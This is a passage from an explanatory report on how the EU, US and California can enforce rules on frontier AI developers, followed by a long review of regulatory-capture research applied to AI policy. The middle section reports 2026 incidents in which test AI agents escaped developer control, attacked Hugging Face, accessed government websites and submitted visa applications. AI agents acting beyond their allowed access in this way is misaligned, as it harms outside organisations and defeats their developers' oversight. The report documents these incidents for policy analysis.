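If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on auditors the developer chooses. Such an inspection would be far more informative than another exchange of letters, but the Commission had not announced one by early December.

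### Fines, orders and bans

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every nine minutes.

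Corrective orders can be more useful than fines because they deal with the cause of the problem. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can first open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises. US authorities generally have to get such orders from a court or through a settlement.

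As a last resort, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's view that companies' warnings about their own systems may be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The ban is much easier to impose than one on a frontier model because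 it covers a narrow product with few defenders. Withdrawing a general-purpose model would disrupt every European business that had built on it.

### What would a fine deter?

The arithmetic of deterrence is simple. A company that cares only about money compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Take an illustrative developer with annual turnover of $60 billion, or $5 billion a month. Its maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, which is $1.8 billion. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of paying that sum, the expected cost is

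0.10 × $1.8 billion = $180 million.

The developer earns that much in about 26 hours. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of the fine, because a developer that delays a new model can keep selling the old one. But even if a month's delay for safety work cost only a tenth of a month's revenue, or $500 million, breaking the rule would still be cheaper. The chance of the maximum fine would have to rise to about 28% for the expected fine to equal the cost of the delay.

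A market ban changes the result. Assume that European customers provide a fifth of the developer's revenue, or $1 billion a month, and that the Commission would keep the model off the market for six months. The company would then lose $6 billion in sales as well as paying the fine. At the same 10% chance, the expected cost is

0.10 × ($1.8 billion + $6 billion) = $780 million.

Now the month's delay is cheaper. If the chance of a fine stayed at 10%, a chance of a ban only a little over 5% would be enough to make the delay cheaper.

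The calculation is weak because it assumes that a ban is as likely as a fine. Regulators usually hesitate more over harsher penalties, and a ban would anger European customers and probably the US government. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, notes that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed Trump. The Act's penalty for ignoring a withdrawal order is another fine under the same 3% ceiling, so the threat of a ban works best on companies that want to keep doing business in Europe. Most frontier developers probably do. The calculation also leaves out their need to protect their reputations and share sales.

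### Control of chips

Controls on chips act earlier than any of these penalties, because training a frontier model requires a very large number of advanced processors. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. The rules give the US government a way to influence foreign developers it can't fine. They don't slow American developers at home, who may buy as many chips as they can afford.

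US officials can also apply export controls to models. They did this to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in summer 2026, which was probably the most forceful action any government took against a frontier developer that year. Their authority came from a law on trade and national security, which did not require the company to have broken a safety rule.

### How did governments respond to the escaped agents?

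The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of these powers. The Hugging Face attack was the best known, but Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October Virkkunen also listed losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations.

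The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the lead in Washington, using a law that long predates AI. The law lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on September 30, one day after technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In mid-October the agency confirmed to CBS News that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered past incidents, safeguards and marketing, and that the agency also intended to question senior executives under oath.

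The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents that they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack outsiders. But his agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order that controls the company's future conduct, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. So an FTC case could eventually impose serious duties on OpenAI or Anthropic, but a large penalty might be years away. The agency had announced no case over the incidents by early December.

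The White House had fewer rules to enforce. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems. MeriTalk reports that his group was still considering whether to require developers to report incidents.

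California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

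OpenAI disputes this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. OpenAI's disclosures do make it easier to sue than a company that has kept quiet. But if Bonta is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI itself decided which facts to disclose.

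The lawsuit relies on two older areas of law. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of improper profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 together. If it counted a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. No court had ruled on any of the claims when the suit was reported.

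The EU has the most detailed law but has moved more cautiously. After its general questions in August, the Commission confirmed in October that it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic specifically. On November 6 it sent both companies further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. As of late November, the Commission had announced no fine or order.

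Part of the difficulty is that the AI Act may not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, because the agents escaped while their developers were still testing them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to provoke legal disputes. The Commission's aim is sensible, but OpenAI has a respectable argument against this reading. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is hard to describe an accidental escape as that kind of test.

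Australia was among the victims, according to Bonta's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Australia had entered 2026 without a statute for frontier models, having decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. It could investigate unauthorised access to its own systems, but it would find it much harder to change how a company in San Francisco tests its models. Australia didn't bring the Californian lawsuit, but it will benefit if Bonta wins an order for safer testing.

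### Did the law cause the pauses?

No government is known to have ordered OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's later delay to its next model. When OpenAI first paused, the EU's powers were new and California had not yet opened its formal investigation. The immediate cause was therefore almost certainly the companies' own choice.

The law may still have influenced that choice. A company that changed nothing after a known accident would look worse in a negligence suit or before the FTC. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a pause could be partly a legal duty if a framework called for one. These motives are difficult to separate from alarm inside the companies, pressure from staff and fear of bad publicity before a share sale. Anthropic's delay came after months of subpoenas and investigations, but also after Amodei had publicly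 argued for slowing down.

Under the summer's export controls, Anthropic could not bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it judged them safe enough, because officials controlled the timing. By contrast, a developer that pauses by choice decides when it has done enough and can resume without explaining why. That difference would matter most when a rival was about to overtake the developer.

### Speed, staff and reach

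The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. California was much quicker. A senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and it took effect a year later, but only seven months after that, the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in its definition of an incident. Amodei warned that a far more dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, which is roughly the time California needed to pass a law that most large developers could accept.

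Legislators can partly avoid this problem by writing broad duties. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without listing every one, so the Commission can apply it to a danger nobody foresaw in 2021. Virkkunen has defended the Act by arguing that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the Commission won't apply them during testing. Broad duties also leave more to interpretation, which gives companies more to dispute in court. SB 53 instead requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them.

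Investigations can be slow even when the law is already in place. The Commission sent its second set of questions more than two months after its first, whereas the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

Expert staff are scarce too. McNeil reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was adding 38 people to monitor companies around the world. That is about one new official for each company that received questions in August. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, an advocacy group, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has reason to recommend a high number, but 38 additional people are probably too few to check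 the claims of every major developer.

Without that capacity, the regulator has to believe what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups note that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify how much computing a company used and what its evaluations found. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could be a cheap way to learn what an inspector would miss. Bonta's complaint lists eight lawyers under his name, so his office can argue a case, but it also needs people who can tell whether OpenAI's new safeguards work.

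The last difficulty is enforcing the AI Act once a model has been released openly, so that anyone can download its weights. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those the Commission questioned. Open release doesn't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties either. But the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Existing users could keep running the model on their own machines even if the Commission ordered the developer to stop distributing it and asked hosting sites to remove it. The threat of a ban is therefore much stronger before an open release than after it.

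A foreign developer with no customers or assets in Europe has little reason to obey EU regulators, and even less to obey California's. Export controls on chips can still slow such a company down, but they can't be counted on to stop it. Nvidia designed its H800 chip to comply with the first American export rules, and Chinese companies bought large numbers of them before the Commerce Department banned their sale to China in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its 2024 model V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

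## How does an industry capture its regulator?

Government officials decide which incidents involving frontier developers to investigate and what penalties to seek, so the developers have good reason to try to influence them. Economists and political scientists have studied such influence in older industries for decades. They have found that companies often win softer treatment from regulators, but they have found much less evidence that companies control whole agencies.

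### What an industry wants and how it pays

The best-known theory of capture comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. ProMarket (2022) traces it to a study of American electricity companies, in which Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. Stigler proposed an explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now closely associate the article with "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase.

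Stigler starts from the fact that government, unlike companies, can lawfully force people to do things. An industry might use this power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

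Control of entry also explains why industries often prefer regulation to cash. In Stigler's time, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with anyone who built a new refinery, so they preferred the quotas, which cost the public twice as much.

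The industry gives political parties "votes and resources" in exchange for favorable regulation. The resources include campaign contributions, executives' time as fundraisers and jobs for party workers. Stigler also guessed that some legislators receive their reward through their private businesses. He thought this might be why so many politicians are lawyers, since any company can send work to a congressman's law firm.

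Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited their weight, and railways, which were losing short-distance freight to them, wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across 48 states, Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. The finding about roads is weaker evidence of capture, because a legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on stronger roads. His other test, on when states began licensing 11 occupations, gave weaker results, with more than half of its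 coefficients statistically insignificant.

### Why can five firms beat 200 million people?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson had already largely explained why a democracy would grant favours that hurt most of its voters. A large group may have a lot to gain in total, but if each member gains only a little, nobody has much reason to work for it. Members also get the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

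Take an imaginary safety rule that would cost five firms $2 billion each and give 200 million people benefits worth $100 each. The benefits come to $20 billion and the costs to $10 billion, so the rule is well worth having. Now suppose that a $50 million campaign would reduce the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. To a single firm, that reduction is worth

0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million.

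The firm would do well to pay for the whole campaign itself, even if the other four contributed nothing.

The public could match the campaign's spending if each person gave 25 cents. But collecting 25 cents from a stranger costs more than 25 cents, and a person who ignores the request still gets the $100 if the rule passes. If one person in a thousand gave $10, the public would raise only $2 million. Most people won't hear of the rule at all, because keeping track of regulation takes time and $100 is a small reward for it.

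Elections don't reliably solve the problem. People vote rarely and on many policies at once, so a politician who helps the firms may lose very few votes over a policy that costs each person $100. Stigler points out that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten efforts to elect somebody more obliging.

The public does better when another group with a lot at stake is on its side. Stigler noticed that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, probably because livestock farmers, who would have paid the higher fees, could organise against licensing. He also knew that an industry's largest firms don't get everything they want. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

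Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made these limits central to the theory. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, describes a regulator who needs support from both producers and consumers. Imagine that the regulator sets a price. A higher price pleases the industry, as long as it increases profit, and annoys consumers. The regulator gets the most support at the price where

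support gained per dollar of profit × profit gained per dollar of price = support lost per dollar of price.

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a slight cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. The regulator will therefore set a lower price than a monopolist would, provided consumers react at all. It usually won't cut the price so far that it eliminates profit, because the industry will reward it for allowing some.

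Peltzman says that he and Stigler reached this conclusion at the same time. The conclusion implies that regulators should favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms, as the total to be shared shrinks or grows. When Peltzman went back to the electricity study, he noticed that its estimates of regulation's effect changed over time, from no difference to prices in 1912 to a reduction of about 10% by 1937.

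On Peltzman's account, the safety rule is more likely to end in a compromise than in outright defeat. The agency might weaken it so that each firm pays $1 billion and each person gets benefits worth $60. The rule would then produce $12 billion of benefits for $5 billion of costs, a net gain of $7 billion instead of $10 billion. This is weak capture, because the public still does better with the rule than without it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter take a regulation's benefits and subtract its ordinary costs and the loss from capture, which is $3 billion in this example. It would be strong capture if the firms also won immunity from lawsuits and the resulting carelessness cost the public another $8 billion, because the loss would then be $11 billion and the rule would do more harm than good.

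Stigler's airlines wanted regulation because it kept competitors out, but the five firms want less of it. When an industry gets regulation weakened or removed, Moss and Carpenter call it "corrosive capture", and they think it is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described. Stigler and many of his followers recommended deregulation as the cure for capture, but in cases of corrosive capture that would give the industry what it wanted.

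### Money and jobs

Outright bribery of US regulators is probably rare. Moss and Carpenter believe unspoken bargains are much more common. In these bargains, officials expect a campaign contribution or a job that no one has promised them.

The evidence that campaign contributions buy votes in Congress is weak. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to make legislators less likely to vote as the donors wanted.

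Money seems to matter more in enforcement, which gets less publicity. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement actions against American banks that lobbied than against those that didn't. Good behaviour doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse. But banks choose whether to lobby, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the result.

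A company can also use political spending to warn a regulator that it is willing to fight. *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) studied inspections at 63 privately operated nuclear reactors and the political spending of their parent companies. The biggest spenders complied less with the rules, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored them less. An agency with few staff might reasonably avoid a company that will appeal every finding to Congress, even if nobody at the agency wants the company's money.

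The revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, is thought to make officials lenient, since an official who hopes to work for a company has reason to please it. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested this at the US Patent Office, where examiners often leave to join the firms that file patent applications for clients. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The additional patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them less often.

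At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, the prospect of a private job seems to have had the opposite effect. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how aggressively they enforced the law by how much of investors' losses they recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who went on to private law firms had been more aggressive, though there was some evidence of leniency in the Washington office.

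The difference probably comes from what impresses future employers in each job. A patent examiner can please a future employer by approving its applications, while an SEC trial lawyer gets noticed by winning difficult cases, because law firms that defend companies want somebody who knows how the SEC wins. If this is right, the revolving door should do the most damage where officials grant permissions in private, and the least where they build a public record of enforcement.

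Some former officials are valuable mainly for the people they know. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

### Information, detail and a shared outlook

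Regulators also depend on companies for facts. Only the five firms in the example know exactly what the safety rule would cost them. They have a reason to exaggerate, but the agency can't ignore them, since they may be telling the truth. Moss and Carpenter describe a theoretical analysis by Nolan McCarty, which finds that regulators of complex industries may make decisions that favour industry even while pursuing the public interest, because they need specialised information that only businesses have. In some cases, the result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

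Public comments on draft rules offer a way to test whether companies gain from this. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses had asked for, and did so more as the business share of the comments grew. They didn't appear to respond this way to other commenters. The study measured only the direction of the changes, so it doesn't show how much they were worth.

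An agency's reply to a comment is a poor sign that the comment influenced the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from wealthy groups only to reject them, and Love thinks they did so to defend themselves in court. The paper also describes a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. This gives an advantage to groups that can afford to produce such comments.

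Wealthy groups can also overwhelm an agency with information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". Companies submit so much technical material that small advocacy groups can't keep up, and officials spend most of their time answering the companies. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its drafts, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Industry then sent about four-fifths of the formal comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Some imbalance is normal because companies know their own factories, but with a gap this large, officials drafting many of the rules would have heard almost nothing from anyone who wanted them stricter.

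However, when Tran and colleagues studied responses to 40 requests for comment on AI policy, they found that businesses cited fewer sources than universities or civil society groups did.

Companies may have the most influence over officials who already think as they do. Moss and Carpenter credit James Kwak with the idea of cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public. Moss and Carpenter also report Luigi Zingales's concern that special interests might capture the academic economists whom agencies treat as neutral experts. An agency could then follow the industry's view without speaking to a lobbyist.

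Cultural capture is hard to measure because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook behaves much like one persuaded by good evidence. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) examines an intensive two-week economics course, partly funded by corporations, that almost half of American federal judges attended. Afterwards those judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulatory agencies more often, though the course had offered them no bribe or job. It may well have taught them sound economics, and judges aren't regulators, but the study shows that two weeks of teaching can change how experienced officials decide cases.

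### Why a lenient rule proves nothing

Stigler thought researchers could work out the real purpose of a regulation from its effects. If an industry gained, that was probably the intention. But the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

A regulator can be lenient for reasons other than capture. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compares how federal and state supervisors rated the same American banks, many of which they take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study found no support for self-interest, including the hope of a job in banking, as the reason. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had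 fewer resources. Their leniency was still harmful, since banks failed more often where the gap between the two regulators was wider.

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof deals with this problem by requiring evidence that industry meant to shift the policy and plausibly did. Suppose the agency in the example weakened its safety rule. The five firms would gain $5 billion, but their lobbying might not be why the agency acted. The agency might have learned that the original rule was unworkable, or feared that a court would strike it down. A new agency head might dislike regulation. Moss and Carpenter report a second study by Gordon and Hafer, which found that political appointees at the US mine safety agency affected enforcement beyond any influence from industry.

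To prove capture, an investigator would need records from both the firms and the agency. Emails might show that the firms asked for a particular exemption and that agency staff opposed it on good evidence. If the agency then adopted the firms' wording after a meeting, without new evidence, the case would be strong. It would be stronger if the agency had refused the same request from a group with less money.

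Many famous accusations of capture fall short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it," he wrote. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to favour the railways.

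In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Moss and Decker, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarise, found no evidence that existing stations had used improper influence to get this decision, although later writers assumed the stations had arranged it to keep out competitors. The stations had little need to use such influence, because every major group from listeners to radio manufacturers agreed with the decision. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest American case to full proof of capture, but even there they find no conclusive evidence that the airlines' own efforts caused the Board's policies.

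### Do people allege capture too freely?

Carpenter and Moss are sure that people diagnose regulatory capture too readily. They blame simple models in which capture is almost inevitable, and a habit of treating correlation as proof. They also complain that accusers tend to move quickly from alleging capture to demanding deregulation. Engstrom (2013) also calls for rigour, since nobody can say that an agency has abandoned the public interest without first deciding what the public interest required. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that there is no accepted standard for how much bias amounts to capture, or for whether a single weakened rule is enough.

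In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro (2012) thinks that if an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that companies propose, people should presume it is captured unless the agency shows otherwise, because it is failing to take precautions. He accepts that an agency can adopt a policy that industry favours without ignoring the public.

Shapiro has a point about secrecy, because companies don't usually record an intention to harm the public, and an investigator may have no power to demand their emails. Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of intent also works badly for cultural capture. If officials picked up the industry's outlook at university, the industry may never have intended to influence them, but the public loses just as much.

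But Shapiro's presumption would have condemned the radio commission. It would also penalise agencies for agreeing with companies that are right. The proof required should depend on what the accusation would lead to. A long run of decisions in an industry's favour is enough reason to publish an agency's meetings or send in auditors, since a mistake would do little harm. Abolishing the agency would do a great deal of harm if the accusation were wrong, or if the capture were only weak, so it should require something close to Carpenter and Moss's full standard.

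### What do the studies support?

The best studies of influence each prove only part of the case for capture. Yackee and Yackee give good evidence that businesses tried to change rules and that agencies changed them in the businesses' favor, but they don't show that the public lost. The public interest is easier to identify in the case of the patent examiners, because only the owners of bad patents benefit from them. But the firms may have hired these examiners for their skill, without intending to get leniency in return. Lambert's study of banks probably comes closest to meeting the standard, since banks lobby deliberately and the regulators were easier on banks that were riskier than average.

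These studies make it hard to believe that companies get nothing for their efforts, but they also contradict Stigler's claim that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Patent examiners noticeably favoured their future employers but still rejected many of their applications, and some of the SEC lawyers with the most to gain from industry were the toughest. This fits Moss and Carpenter's view that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Good evidence links lobbying and business comments to softer treatment, at least where few voters are watching. The evidence on the revolving door is mixed, and there is little direct evidence that cultural capture changes what regulators do.

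Most of these studies would miss cases where an industry persuades an agency never to propose a rule, because they start with a rule, an inspection or an application and examine who got their way. If no rule is proposed, there are no comments to count and no final text to compare with a draft. The EPA's informal contacts with industry came mostly while the agency was still deciding what to propose. Weak capture may therefore be more common than the proven cases suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

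## Has AI policy been captured?

Critics accuse AI companies of capturing policy in two opposite ways. Some think the leading developers play up the dangers of AI to get strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Others think the industry blocks or weakens any rule that would cost it money. Both could be true, of different companies, but the resulting laws would differ. Laws would burden newcomers most if the leaders were shutting out rivals, and would be late, weak or missing if the industry were blocking regulation.

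### Do safety rules shut out rivals?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of this kind in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was using fear to capture regulators. He also blamed it for a rush of US state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had made similar complaints since 2023. In May of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later accused Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture regulation.

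Stigler's theory makes the suspicion reasonable. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who enters its market, and a licence requirement provides that control. Ordinary paperwork can also favour large companies. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion.

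The companies wouldn't have to be insincere for this to happen. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. In Yandle's example, Baptists made the moral case for banning Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that safety rules are particularly vulnerable because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. Dickinson cites Metcalf for the reasons: AI changes quickly, regulators know less than companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. But these conditions would help companies weaken rules as much as tighten them.

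The laws are the best evidence against Sacks's accusation. California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, as Amodei pointed out in his response. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's customers, so it would gain little by harming them. The cost of training a frontier model is also a much bigger obstacle than the cost of publishing a safety plan. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and one of them, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

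Anthropic has also asked for looser rules. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science of model testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (quoted in Yew and Judge, 2025, *Anti-Regulatory AI*). A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors wouldn't normally argue this.

Still, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may try to turn their own practices into regulation, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety frameworks before it required them. But the competitors that would have to catch up are other large developers, and the public probably benefits if they do.

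Open-model advocates have a stronger complaint than start-ups do. Nobody can recall copies of a model once they have been downloaded, so a law that assumes developers keep control of their models favours closed ones, whatever the size of the company. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout SB 1047. These advocates have commercial interests too, and they have sometimes won. In 2021 Google asked the EU to clarify that the AI Act didn't cover open-source software, and Yew and Judge note that the final Act exempts it, except in high-risk systems.

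No frontier law in force by December 2026 is good evidence for the charge that leading developers are using safety rules to shut out newcomers. The charge would deserve another look if Congress enacted Anthropic's proposal to let an agency block dangerous models, because officials could also use that power to block a leading developer's competitors.

### Is the industry keeping rules weak?

Companies have put more effort into opposing rules than into requesting them. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. Early in the debate, Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reported that IBM had around ten full-time lobbyists on AI and that Meta had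 thirty lobbyists.

The industry has been much happier with agreements it can leave than with binding rules. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts this with the reaction to SB 1047, which large parts of the industry fought even though it covered only a narrow class of models. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive of it in private.

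Companies reply that differing US state laws are expensive to follow and that heavy regulation would help China. They have a point about state laws, since California and New York will soon set different deadlines for reporting incidents. But a single strict federal law would solve that problem just as well as a weak one. The argument about China is harder to assess because companies can use it against almost any rule, and experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly used it.

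Wei and colleagues stress that lobbying isn't the same as capture. Officials need technical knowledge that companies have, and a company may lobby hard and lose. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, went to work with the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. His case is a striking example of the revolving door, but the Act still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the code of practice.

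### What do the studies show?

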